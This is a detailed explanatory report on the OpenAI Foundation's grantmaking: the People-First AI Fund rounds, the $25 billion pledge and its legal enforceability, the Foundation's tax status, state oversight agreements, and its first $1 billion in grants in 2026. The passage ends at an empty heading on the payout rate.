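OpenAI took applications from September 8 to October 8, 2025. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) required applicants to be public charities based and working mainly in the United States. Their annual budgets had to be under $10 million, and OpenAI would mainly consider those above $500,000. It excluded groups that planned to pass the money on to others. Two days after applications opened, OpenAI added that centers within larger institutions could not apply either, even if their own budgets were small.

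The call covered three areas. The first was AI literacy, which included training teachers, faith leaders and other trusted people to explain AI. The second was "community innovation", in which residents help decide how places like schools, libraries and clinics use AI. The third was economic opportunity, which included preparing young people for new kinds of jobs.

Nearly 3,000 organizations applied, and about 7 percent received grants. Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits* describes a multi-stage human review with external experts. The board made the final decisions, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI had published its eligibility rules and priorities, but not how reviewers would weigh them against each other.

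On December 3, 2025, the Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 groups, an average of about $195,000 each. Applicants had described projects involving AI, but the grants were unrestricted, so recipients did not have to spend the money on those projects.

### Grants chosen by the board

The Foundation reserved $9.5 million of the first $50 million for organizations that the board itself would select. The business magazine Black Enterprise reported that OpenAI wanted to back nonprofits with "transformative AI initiatives" in areas like health.

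In spring 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* named six recipients, five of them in health. Dollar For helps patients get medical bills forgiven, and Every Cure looks for new uses for existing drugs. CareMessage sends health information to low-income patients by text message. OCHIN helps rural and community clinics adopt digital tools. The Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research is building an AI assistant to help doctors reanalyze the genetics of undiagnosed rare diseases. The sixth, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, will train local reporters to use AI.

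These grants averaged about $1.6 million, eight times the average in the open call. The Foundation did not publish the individual amounts or explain how the board had found the six recipients. The Manton Center is part of Boston Children's Hospital, so the open call's rule against centers in larger institutions would have excluded it. Funders often approach established organizations directly, and these groups had more experience using AI than most applicants. But direct selection gave a board made up mostly of the company's directors full discretion over almost a fifth of the money.

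### The second open call

Applications reopened on June 15, 2026, for one month. In the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026), the Foundation replaced the earlier areas with three new priorities:

- Community support services, especially legal aid, public benefits and help for people with disabilities.
- Arts and cultural organizations, including museums and libraries.
- Local journalism and media, including groups that teach people to navigate news and information in a world with AI.

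AI literacy and economic opportunity were no longer areas of their own, although the Foundation was by then planning a separate program on jobs. The Foundation kept the budget limits but expected to favor groups with budgets between $1 million and $8 million. It also admitted some organizations that pass grants on to other groups, because they can reach grassroots groups that struggle to get money from large funders. These intermediaries could not receive unrestricted grants.

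The Grant Brief (2026), a newsletter about funding opportunities, listed the maximum grant as 10 percent of a group's annual budget. A cap like this keeps recipients from depending too heavily on one funder, but it also allows larger grants to groups with larger budgets. A charity with a budget of $8 million could get up to $800,000, and one with a budget of $500,000 could get up to $50,000.

On October 1, 2026, the Foundation announced $50 million for 163 groups in 35 states and Washington, D.C. Most had not received a grant in the first round.

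| Batch | Announced | Recipients | Total | Average grant | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First open call | December 2025 | 208 | $40.5 million | about $195,000 | Application |
| Board-directed grants | Spring 2026 | 6 | $9.5 million | about $1.6 million | Board selection |
| Second open call | October 2026 | 163 | $50 million | about $307,000 | Application |

One $50 million round is about 0.03 percent of the Foundation's $167 billion in assets. A 5 percent payout would be about $8.35 billion, enough for 167 such rounds. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first awards were "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources.

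The fund is large by the standards of community grantmaking, and Howard's complaint is about the size of the institution behind it. The $50 million is more than twice what the nonprofit granted in total from 2018 through 2024. It is also five times the size of an open call for community-led AI projects that Humanity AI (2026), a group of foundations, announced that September.

### What recipients planned and achieved

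Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000 in the first round, or 10 percent of its budget that year. It proposed to research two possible apps. One would record rehearsals and add a bookmark whenever the conductor gave a cue, so young musicians could later read the conductor's comments alongside the matching clip. Executive director Lindsey Nova told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the app would not replace the conductor or the work of learning an instrument. The orchestra promised only to explore the idea and could keep the money even if it built neither app.

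Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina, a recipient in the second round, helps rural schools claim public funding for students' mental health care and uses AI for back-office work. According to the OpenAI Foundation, its partner schools doubled their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and tripled the number of students getting care. The Foundation reported these gains when it announced the 2026 grant, so the grant did not produce them. It didn't say how many students were involved or how much of the improvement came from AI.

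Before its grant, Dollar For had helped more than 47,000 patients clear over $150 million in medical debt, or about $3,200 each. Its founder, Jared Walker, said that with AI the organization was on a path to serve nine times as many patients and eliminate $1 billion in debt.

Every Cure's work is closest to the Foundation's larger programs in science. Every Cure's software scores about 3,000 approved drugs against about 18,500 diseases, more than 55 million pairs, so that specialists can concentrate on the most promising matches. The grant is meant to double the number of matches the organization can evaluate. A drug with a high score for a disease may still not help patients who have it.

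The Foundation said that lessons from 2025 had shaped the second round, but it has apparently not published an evaluation of either round. Unrestricted grants are hard to evaluate because charities combine the money with their other funds. Still, the Foundation could ask all 208 first-round recipients which AI tools they tried and which they kept using, and the answers would be useful to thousands of other nonprofits.

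### Money for local journalism

Local newsrooms get money from both the Foundation and the company, sometimes through the same intermediaries. In the second round, the Foundation supported Honolulu Civil Beat, which uses AI to make records about Hawaii's legislature easier to search. It also funded the American Journalism Project, which invests in nonprofit newsrooms, and the Colorado News Collaborative, which connects 200 news organizations and is setting up a network where they can learn about AI.

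The company's support for local news started earlier. Deck (2024) reported in *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* that OpenAI and Microsoft were backing a program for big-city newspapers. The program has provided grants, engineering help and AI credits to papers including the *Philadelphia Inquirer* and the *Seattle Times*, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI renewed its $5 million in support for the American Journalism Project. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that the company gave the Lenfest program another $10 million in September, half in cash and half in product credits. The credits and the press descriptions suggest that the company paid for these deals.

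The American Journalism Project received support from OpenAI in July and from the Foundation in October. OpenAI also paid for Axios to expand its local news service into cities such as Pittsburgh and Kansas City in 2025, and Axios is now a partner in the training that the Foundation is funding at Lenfest.

In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Richard Tofel (2026), who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, urges newsrooms to be careful about OpenAI's funding. He estimates that OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, including grants from the People-First AI Fund, and that this is far more than Microsoft or Google has given. He thinks OpenAI almost certainly regards the spending as marketing that may encourage people to use its products and soften demands for regulation. News publishers are also fighting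 OpenAI in court over its use of their articles to train AI models without payment.

Tofel expects the money to stop eventually. Facebook was once a major funder of news but later withdrew, and Google largely did too. He therefore advises newsrooms not to build long-term plans around OpenAI's support. He also wants them to tell readers when an AI company has paid for a new tool, even if the money came through an intermediary, and to spend more on investigating AI companies.

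Tofel would still take the money, because a newsroom that bans some donors invites doubts about whether it can cover them fairly and may appear to endorse the donors it accepts. Tofel discloses occasional consulting work for Lenfest and the American Journalism Project, which gives readers some reason to discount this view. Tofel also treats all of OpenAI's giving as corporate and argues that corporations owe their first duty to shareholders. That argument applies to the company's grants but not directly to the Foundation's, because a charity has no shareholders.

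There is little public evidence of pressure on newsrooms. Werdmuller, who is no AI enthusiast, took part in the Lenfest program as ProPublica's senior director of technology. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026), Werdmuller reports having "no regrets" and never feeling a need to abandon the newsroom's very careful approach to AI. But ProPublica is large and unusually independent, and a newsroom with six employees might find it harder to risk offending a funder.

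### Did the grants buy goodwill?

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, criticized the first awards. Larks (2025), in *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants*, saw no real criterion except spreading the money over as many politicians' constituencies as possible. Erich Grunewald called it the "most PR-optimized list of donations" imaginable, but accepted that many of the charities do some good. David Nash suggested counting the grants as part of OpenAI's marketing budget.

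The second round fits Larks's theory poorly. A funder trying to please as many members of Congress as possible could have covered all 50 states with 163 grants, but the Foundation reached only 35.

The suspicion is more plausible for California, where the attorney general was deciding whether to accept OpenAI's restructuring and where the organized opposition was based. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Coalition Challenges OpenAI’s Nonprofit Governance* describes EyesOnOpenAI's members as California foundations and nonprofits, the same sector that the fund supports. OpenAI announced the fund during the attorney general's review and closed applications on October 8, 2025, less than three weeks before it completed the restructuring. In the final weeks of the review, nearly 3,000 nonprofits were waiting for an answer from OpenAI and had a reason not to criticize the company. There is no evidence that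 OpenAI planned this.

The December grantees included critics of OpenAI. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups that belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, received $450,000, more than twice the average grant. Its executive director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to every charity. PICO planned to stay in the coalition and keep pressing the Foundation to give more.

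This is good evidence that the Foundation did not demand silence, at least from PICO. It is weak evidence about the other recipients, since a charity that held back criticism in the hope of another grant would be unlikely to announce it. OpenAI had treated some coalition members much less generously. It subpoenaed the internal communications of several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and advocates regarded this as intimidation.

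Whether California got more than its share is harder to judge. *Cash-starved OpenAI BURNS $50M on ultra-woke causes* (2025), from the conservative outlet the Blaze, names about 15 first-round recipients. Roughly half are in California, home to about one in nine Americans, but the Blaze picked those names to show that the money went to progressive causes, so they are not a fair sample. A better test would compare California's share of all the grants with its share of eligible nonprofits, which none of these critics does.

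Even a high share could have an innocent explanation, because the commission had held its listening sessions in California and nonprofits there probably heard about the fund early. Another commenter on the forum similarly suggested that the list might partly reflect who had attended OpenAI's nonprofit events and could apply at short notice.

The Blaze's complaint also makes it less likely that the grants were meant to win goodwill in Washington. Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress in December 2025, and a company seeking their favor would have been unlikely to fund the groups that the Blaze was attacking. The choice of groups is easier to explain as an attempt to please California's leaders, or as the result of who applied.

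No nonprofit seems to have publicly turned down a People-First grant. Groups that object to the money can choose not to apply, which leaves no record. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, one of the coalition's leaders, called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion. Bracy objects to who controls the money, so better grants would not resolve her objection.

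### The case for unrestricted grants and the link to AGI

The fund supports only US groups, few of which specialize in technology. One second-round recipient is planning a searchable archive of jazz concerts, which would be useful with today's AI and has little to do with AGI. Nick Laing, another forum commenter, estimated that global health charities do 10 to 1,000 times as much good as most of the first-round recipients. Laing gave no calculation, but the comparison makes it fair to ask whether US-only grants suit a mission that covers everyone.

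The best argument for the fund is that people often meet new technology through institutions they already trust. Someone who loses disability benefits may go to a legal aid office, and that office will serve its clients better if its staff understand AI. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, for example, is testing AI to take in new cases and produce material in several languages. This kind of work prepares communities for AI in general, but it would do much less about the dangers of systems far more capable than today's, which the nonprofit's 2024 grants mainly addressed.

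Unrestricted money suits groups like these because they know their own needs better than a distant funder does. An earlier program by Press Forward, which supports local news, offers some evidence. It gave each of 205 newsrooms two unrestricted grants of $50,000 over two years, about $20 million in all. According to Nieman Lab, a journalism site, the money helped small outlets fill gaps and try new things but was too little to cover much, especially hiring. The average People-First grant is two to three times what each of those newsrooms received in total, so it could pay for a new employee for a year or more, though keeping that person would require other money.

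A simple application also saves time for the more than 90 percent of applicants who don't get a grant. Adam Hertzman, a consultant who helped the Pittsburgh orchestra apply, was surprised that more groups hadn't tried, given how easy the process was.

The fund's rules don't favor any particular AI product, but they do favor applicants interested in AI. In the second round, the OpenAI Foundation promised that an applicant's choice of AI tools would not affect its decision, and recipients may use any product or none. This prevents the most obvious abuse, paying charities to become ChatGPT customers. But competitive applicants had to show "a genuine interest" in learning about, experimenting with or applying AI. A legal aid office that had already concluded its clients were better off without AI would have had trouble winning a grant, although one that reached that conclusion after receiving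 a grant could keep it.

Humanity AI set different terms for its $10 million call. It invited communities both to build their own AI and to challenge AI that does not serve them. For projects that rely on AI models, it prioritizes models that anyone can download and modify over closed ones like those behind ChatGPT.

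## The October 2025 pledge of $25 billion and the law that governs its use

In its October 28, 2025 announcement of the recapitalization, Taylor wrote that the Foundation would "initially focus on a $25B commitment across two areas". The commitment is 500 times the size of the Foundation's first community fund.

The first area was "Health and curing diseases". Taylor said this work would start with activities like creating open health datasets and funding scientists. The second was "Technical solutions to AI resilience". Taylor described resilience as maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks, and compared this area to the cybersecurity industry, which grew up around the internet and now protects power grids, hospitals and banks.

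The word "technical" narrows a description that could otherwise cover almost any work on AI. It would include software that detects cloned voices, but probably not a retraining program for laid-off workers. The Foundation has since added programs for jobs and for communities. On a plain reading, their grants don't count toward the $25 billion, so the Foundation's total giving is larger than the amount it has given toward the pledge.

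Taylor gave no end date and no split between the two areas, and did not explain whether loans, investments in companies or staff costs would count. The pledge was about 19 percent of the Foundation's stake, then valued at $130 billion. The Foundation could keep the promise by spending $5 billion a year for five years or $1 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the stake, for 25 years.

### Who could enforce the pledge

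Probably nobody could enforce the pledge, at least as a promise to spend $25 billion. In US law, a promise to make a gift generally binds the giver only if the recipient gave something in return or reasonably relied on the promise, though some courts are more generous when the recipient is a charity. Taylor's announcement named no recipients, so a cancer institute that had hoped for money could not show that the Foundation had promised it any.

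Members of the public usually can't sue over a charity's spending either. That job falls to the state attorney general, but Rob Bonta of California would have trouble relying on the pledge. His office reached its agreement with OpenAI on October 27, the day before the announcement. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) doesn't mention the $25 billion or set a payout rate. Under a standard clause in it, no other understanding on the same subject binds the two sides.

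The one indirect route is through Bonta's agreement not to object to the recapitalization, which was conditional on OpenAI having left no material facts out of the information it supplied. If that information included a spending plan that OpenAI never meant to carry out, Bonta could argue that the condition had not been met. The documents aren't public, so it is unclear whether they included such a plan.

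The Foundation's legal obligation becomes firmer once it signs a grant agreement with a laboratory, because the laboratory can usually enforce the agreement. If the grant has no unmet conditions, accountants record the unpaid part as "grants payable", a liability on the balance sheet in Form 990. OpenAI left that line blank in its 2024 return. In later returns, that line will be a better guide than any announcement to how much the Foundation owes.

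### The limits on how a charity spends

A charity's directors must use its assets for the purpose in its founding document. The Foundation's mission is broad enough to let its directors spend the whole $25 billion on either AI safety research or the health program. A sports stadium would be harder to justify. Disease research falls in between, because its connection to AGI is clearer when scientists use AI. A court would probably defer to the board's judgment on most such grants.

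Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that the 2024 tax return omits the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission. OpenAI used to say that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The omission may reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, but it probably changes little about how the Foundation may spend its money. The certificate of incorporation, not the tax return, sets the purpose that binds the directors, and the agreement with California ties the Foundation to that certificate.

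Federal tax law also bans private benefit, which means a charity may serve private interests only incidentally. If the Foundation paid hospitals to buy the company's AI products, patients might gain, but so would the company's shareholders, and outsiders owned about 74 percent of the ordinary shares when the recapitalization closed. The grant would be lawful if the gain to those outside shareholders was a minor by-product of helping patients. If the private benefit was substantial, the IRS could revoke the Foundation's tax exemption.

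A separate rule covers excess benefits to insiders, such as directors, senior managers and their families. A charity can still do business with them, as long as it doesn't overpay them. If a director sells a charity consulting work worth $200,000 for $500,000, the excess benefit is $300,000. The director must repay that with interest and owes a tax of 25 percent of it, or $75,000. A director who fails to repay in time owes a further 200 percent, or $600,000. Other directors who knowingly approved the deal can owe tax too.

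According to a commentary in Bloomberg Law, charities with for-profit arms risk accusations of misusing charitable assets or conferring excess benefits. OpenAI reported no excess-benefit transactions for 2024. That year, each of the nonprofit's nine directors received between about $53,000 and $144,000 from related organizations and nothing from the nonprofit itself.

### What the two states required

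The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the Foundation. Delaware's has authority because OpenAI incorporated there. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's has authority because the Foundation operates and holds assets there. California's attorney general can act against any charity that misuses its assets, and can review certain large changes, including closures, mergers and transfers of substantially all of a charity's assets, but ordinary grants don't trigger a review. The state may seek an independent appraisal as part of a review, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office.

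Both states reached agreements with OpenAI in October 2025. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes the California agreement as settling an investigation by Bonta. The clauses below are those in the California agreement that affect charitable spending, notice or reporting.

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | Effect on the Foundation's giving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | Foundation directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public, and must carry out its charitable purpose | Rules out spending outside the mission, but sets no amount or deadline |
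| 13 | The company provides staff, technology and other support that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | Lets the Foundation save money for grants, and gives its board the last word in disputes over support |
| 17 | The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | Requires no information about grants |
| 18 | Members of a Foundation board committee are available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | Lets officials ask about grants in private |
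| 19 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker control rights or a headquarters outside California | Requires no notice of grants, sales of ordinary shares or a decision to drop the pledge |
| 20 | The Foundation pays for outside experts if the state needs them to review those changes | Does not extend to reviews of grants |
| 21 | Directors who sit on both boards take yearly training on their duties to each | Leaves the training to the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers |
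| 24 | A San Francisco court resolves disputes | Gives the state a place to enforce the other clauses |

Clause 6 also describes the Foundation's charitable assets in California as benefiting "the People of California", but it doesn't reserve any share of the grants for them. The Foundation's mission also covers everyone else.

According to Not For Private Gain, Delaware's terms include similar clauses on directors' duties, company support, public reports, meetings, notice and training. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to study the deal. Her three aims were to put safety ahead of profit, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to make sure it was treated fairly, both financially and in its access to the company's technology, and they did not include a minimum rate of giving.

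This omission is understandable, since both offices were reviewing a corporate restructuring rather than a grant program. But they had more bargaining power then than they are likely to have again, and they could easily have added a payout floor to a document that already covers board training and the location of the headquarters.

Outsiders can check only some of the terms. When Not For Private Gain reviewed them in September 2026, the company had not yet published its first annual report, which was due around late October. There was no public information about how often the meetings with state officials took place or what they covered. The agreement under which the company supports the Foundation was also private.

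### How the Foundation qualifies as a public charity

The Foundation's tax classification depends on a test of its income that excludes most of its wealth. For 2024, OpenAI reported it as a publicly supported charity. Such a charity normally has to get at least a third of its total support from the public, measured over five years. Total support includes gifts and investment income such as interest and dividends. It excludes gains from selling assets and increases in the value of shares the charity still holds.

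From 2020 through 2024, the nonprofit received $7,693,730 in contributions and $1,175,096 in investment income. OpenAI counted all of the contributions as public support, so the calculation was:

$7,693,730 ÷ ($7,693,730 + $1,175,096) = 86.75 percent

The nonprofit received few donations but passed the test easily because it had even less of the other kinds of income that count. Its interest in the company, soon to be worth $130 billion, didn't enter the calculation. A charity that passes the test for one year also keeps its status for the next, so the 2024 result covered 2025, the year of the recapitalization.

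To guard against charities that depend on a few rich donors, the test counts gifts from any one donor as public support only up to 2 percent of total support, which here was about $177,000. The cap doesn't apply to gifts from governments or other publicly supported charities. OpenAI subtracted nothing under the rule, even though it received about $5 million in 2023, so it presumably treated its large donors as exempt. Sponsors of donor-advised funds, through which many wealthy people give, can qualify for the exemption.

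If one private donor had given the entire 2023 amount, the nonprofit's public support would have been about 32 percent, just under the required third. It could still have tried to qualify under a looser test, which requires 10 percent but also depends on factors such as how hard the charity tries to attract public money and how well its board represents the public.

The Foundation could find the main test harder to meet as it turns shares into cash. Gains from selling shares don't count in the test, but interest on the proceeds does. If the Foundation held $1 billion in cash for a year at 4 percent interest, adding that $40 million to the 2020–2024 figures would cut its public support from 86.75 percent to about 16 percent. A large dividend from the company would have the same effect. The Foundation could respond by spending the cash quickly, raising more from the public or qualifying by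 another route. Ellen Aprill concluded that the Foundation remained a public charity after the recapitalization, but it could later lose that status.

### What private foundation status would change

If the Foundation failed to qualify as a public charity, it would fall under the stricter rules for private foundations, which the IRS would enforce mainly through special taxes rather than by revoking its tax exemption, according to PolicyRisk, a reference site on regulation.

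The 5 percent distribution would have been about $6.5 billion a year at the October 2025 valuation, enough to pay out the $25 billion in less than four years. Taylor's pledge has no penalty comparable to the tax on a foundation that falls short of that distribution, which is 30 percent of the missing amount, and 100 percent if the foundation still doesn't distribute the money.

The limit on business holdings would be more disruptive. A private foundation and its insiders together can generally own no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. The Foundation's 26 percent stake alone exceeded that limit, and its special voting rights could push the figure much higher. It would generally have about five years to reduce a holding it had not bought. Congress made an exception for charities that own an entire business and receive all its profits, like the one behind the food brand Newman's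 Own, but the Foundation would not qualify because outsiders own most of OpenAI.

The rules on self-dealing would also tighten. A public charity can rent an office from one of its directors at a fair price, but a private foundation can use the office only if the director charges nothing. The IRS wouldn't need to show that anyone overpaid. Private foundations also pay a 1.39 percent tax on investment income, including capital gains. If the Foundation sold shares at a gain of $1 billion to fund grants, it would owe $13.9 million.

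These rules create a dilemma for critics who want both faster giving and strong nonprofit control of the company. Private foundation status would guarantee faster giving, but its limit on business holdings could end the Foundation's control. A minimum payout, written into the state agreements or adopted as board policy, would speed up giving without forcing the Foundation to surrender control.

### What the public can see

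Form 990 is the most reliable public record of the Foundation's giving. On it, the Foundation must list each US organization that received more than $5,000 in a year, with the amount and purpose. But Altman did not sign the 2024 return until November 17, 2025, more than ten months after the year ended. On the same schedule, a grant paid in January 2026 would first appear in a return in November 2027.

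The form gives less detail about grants to foreign organizations, which charities report by region without publishing the recipients' names. This could become a serious gap if the health program funds many laboratories or hospitals outside the US. The form also doesn't show which of the year's payments belong to a public pledge, so readers would have to sort the grants themselves to track the $25 billion.

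The Foundation's announcements come out sooner and often explain what a recipient plans to do, but they are selective. For example, the Foundation left out the individual amounts of the six People-First grants that its board had chosen. Grant agreements, rejected proposals and the board's reasons for its decisions are not public. OpenAI reported that the nonprofit kept records of board and committee meetings in 2024, but the law doesn't require the nonprofit to publish them.

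State law may eventually require the nonprofit to make audited accounts public. An accountant reviewed its 2024 statements but did not audit them. California generally requires charities with at least $2 million in annual revenue to have an audit and make it available to the public. The nonprofit's revenue was well below that in 2024, but large share sales would take it far above.

The Gates Foundation discloses more about its grants. As a private foundation, it must list in its annual tax return the grants it has paid and those it has approved for future payment, and name foreign recipients. It also publishes audited accounts and a searchable database showing the purpose, amount and length of each grant. The public can therefore see much of the funding for a multiyear program before it is paid.

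Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation publishes annual accounts and lists of the grants it awards. Critics who spoke to The Chronicle of Philanthropy cited its long-established norms of transparency. Like the OpenAI Foundation, it does not routinely publish rejected proposals or full records of board discussions, so OpenAI's secrecy on those points is normal. It is more unusual that a charity of the OpenAI Foundation's size does not publish a complete, current list of its grants. The OpenAI Foundation could do so without a change in the law.

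### Is state supervision enough?

Pressure from the attorneys general, Jennings and Bonta, has already helped change OpenAI's plans and keep the nonprofit in control. Both can investigate the Foundation and go to court if its directors misuse charitable assets. Bonta reserved all rights in the California agreement, which neither side can end alone. Jennings promised that the two offices would continue their "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable".

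Supervision can also be more flexible than a fixed payout rule. A charity that must distribute 5 percent every year may fund weak projects to meet the deadline, or sell shares when the price is low. State officials can consider whether a delay is justified. They can also use their private meetings to learn about a problem long before it appears in a tax return.

But officials can act only on problems they notice, and much of their information comes from OpenAI. Bonta's office stated in the California agreement that it was relying solely on what OpenAI had provided. Aprill and Chan Loui warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that depleted budgets would make it hard for state and federal regulators to intervene effectively. The requirement that the Foundation pay for outside experts helps, but it applies only when the Foundation proposes one of the major changes on the 21-day list.

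Other critics doubt that the Foundation's directors will act independently of the company. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, gave some evidence against this in May 2026, when he testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to AI models. But those requests concerned safety, and there is no comparable public example of the board making a grant the company opposed.

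Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation prefers the approach California took in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. The state required them to preserve their charitable assets, and the deals created new foundations, including The California Endowment, that were governed separately from the insurers. Because these foundations didn't control the insurers, they could give money away without worrying about the effect on the insurers' business. The OpenAI Foundation can still steer OpenAI's business, but state officials have to watch for conflicts that a full separation would have removed.

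State supervision seems better suited to stopping misuse than to making the Foundation give. If directors paid themselves from the $25 billion, Bonta or Jennings would have a straightforward case. But if they spent it very slowly, or on respectable projects with little connection to AGI, the states would have to challenge the board's judgment without an agreed amount, deadline or list of priorities to measure it against.

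### Lawsuits and proposals in 2026

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, challenged OpenAI's restructuring and sued it for $134 billion, slightly more than the Foundation's entire stake was worth in October 2025. At the trial in spring 2026, Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objected that this left out the Foundation's duty to oversee the company, which the states had made central to their terms.

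Two proposed ballot initiatives in California would have gone further than the attorneys general. The first would have created a state board to supervise research nonprofits that had converted to for-profit status or moved charitable assets into a business. It would have applied to organizations with more than $1 billion in assets and a stated mission of research for the public good, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. Few charities other than OpenAI's meet both criteria.

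The board would have seven members with specified expertise. According to the official summary, the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026), the ballot measure would give the board the power to define these organizations' continuing charitable obligations. The board could have used that power to set a deadline for the $25 billion or require a minimum payout. The measure would also require nonprofits like the Foundation to appoint independent directors. The California Secretary of State cleared the measure to gather signatures for the November 2026 ballot.

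The second initiative would apply to AI companies organized as nonprofits or public benefit corporations. Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* describes a commission that would set standards for these companies' public benefit plans and check that they used their assets accordingly. Companies would also need the commission's approval before substantially expanding what their AI systems can do. The commission would therefore regulate AI development as well as charity, a much larger change than enforcing a spending pledge requires.

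OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5 percent stake could affect the Foundation's assets more directly. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had not clarified whether its own contribution would come from new shares, which would dilute every shareholder, or from existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. At the October 2025 valuation, 5 percent of the company was worth about $25 billion, as much as the entire pledge. If the Foundation supplied the whole stake, it would give up nearly a fifth of its holding. The 21-day notice clause wouldn't clearly apply, because the Foundation could hand over ordinary shares and keep the special ones that give it control. The attorneys general could still ask how the gift served the mission.

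## The first $1 billion, March 2026, and the dispute over how fast to spend

On March 24, 2026, five months after the Foundation pledged $25 billion with no end date, Taylor wrote that it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year. The money would go to life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programs. Spending on life sciences and AI resilience would also count toward the $25 billion.

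The OpenAI Foundation initially described the $1 billion as an expectation, which is weaker than a promise. Beaty reported the next day that the Foundation had pledged to grant out that amount, and later that spring the Foundation itself called the plan a "commitment".

The life sciences program, under Jacob Trefethen, had the most detailed plans. It would start with Alzheimer's disease, open health datasets, and deadly or disabling diseases that attract too little funding, though the first step on those underfunded diseases was only a workshop. Wojciech Zaremba's AI resilience program would cover AI's effects on children, defenses against natural and AI-enabled disease outbreaks, and the safety of AI models.

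In March, the jobs program had no named head or list of projects. Taylor wrote that the Foundation was consulting unions, economists, small business owners and others. For community programs, Taylor promised more work like the People-First AI Fund. Taylor's note mentioned Anna Makanju's work with nonprofits only when describing her new job, but by October that work had produced three large funding announcements.

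### What the Foundation had approved by December

The Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars between the start of April, about a week after Taylor's note, and December 1, according to IT之家's summary of the New York Times report. The Foundation reached its goal almost four months early if "invest" meant approving grants, but if it meant paying them, the Foundation has until late March 2027 to pay the rest.

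The $1 billion figure is less well documented than the Foundation's $167 billion in assets. The asset figure comes from the 2025 tax filing, which can't be the source for grants approved in 2026. IT之家 doesn't name its source for the grant figure, but it was most likely the Foundation. It's also unclear what the figure includes, because IT之家's wording translates as "grant commitments", which could cover a program budget that the board approved before anyone chose the recipients.

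The Foundation's announcements provide a partial check. They include Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer’s* (2026), Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Makanju's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, and Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026). The Rockefeller Foundation announced the joint program for cities, and Inside Philanthropy reported the AI resilience figure.

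| Date in 2026 | Program | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Alzheimer's research | More than $100 million | Six research institutions, grants not yet final |
| Spring | People-First AI Fund, grants chosen by the board | $9.5 million | Six nonprofits |
| May | Jobs and the economy | $250 million | None named |
| June | AI resilience | More than $130 million | Grants not yet final |
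| Summer | AI tools for health care teams | $100 million | Common Health Coalition |
| September | Weather and crop forecasts for farmers | $60 million | Six organizations |
| September | Public health data | More than $125 million | Nonprofits and universities |
| October | People-First AI Fund, second open call | $50 million | 163 nonprofits |
| October | Public services in cities | $50 million, including the Rockefeller Foundation's share | None yet, applications open until November 29 |

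These amounts total about $875 million, counting each "more than" figure at its minimum, which leaves roughly $125 million of the reported $1 billion without a matching announcement. The actual remainder is smaller if the "more than" grants exceeded their minimums, and larger by whatever the Rockefeller Foundation is contributing to the cities program.

The gap is much larger if the $1 billion includes only grants to chosen recipients. The jobs program had named no recipients when it launched, and applications for the cities program closed two days before the New York Times report. Without those two programs, the announced total is about $575 million, which leaves roughly $425 million unexplained.

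Grants that have been approved but not announced could account for much of this. Siddarth and Zaremba expected to announce the first jobs projects later in 2026, and Trefethen expected to make more Alzheimer's grants throughout the year. The OpenAI Foundation's news page also lists a program on voice, which isn't in the table. Outsiders may not be able to match the total to a list of recipients until late 2027, when the tax return for 2026 is due.

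About $355 million of the announced money is for life sciences and AI resilience, the two areas covered by the $25 billion pledge of October 2025. That is 1.4 percent of the pledge. At $355 million a year, the Foundation would need about 70 years to fulfill it, although the first year of large grants is a poor guide to how fast the Foundation will spend later.

### The payout rate

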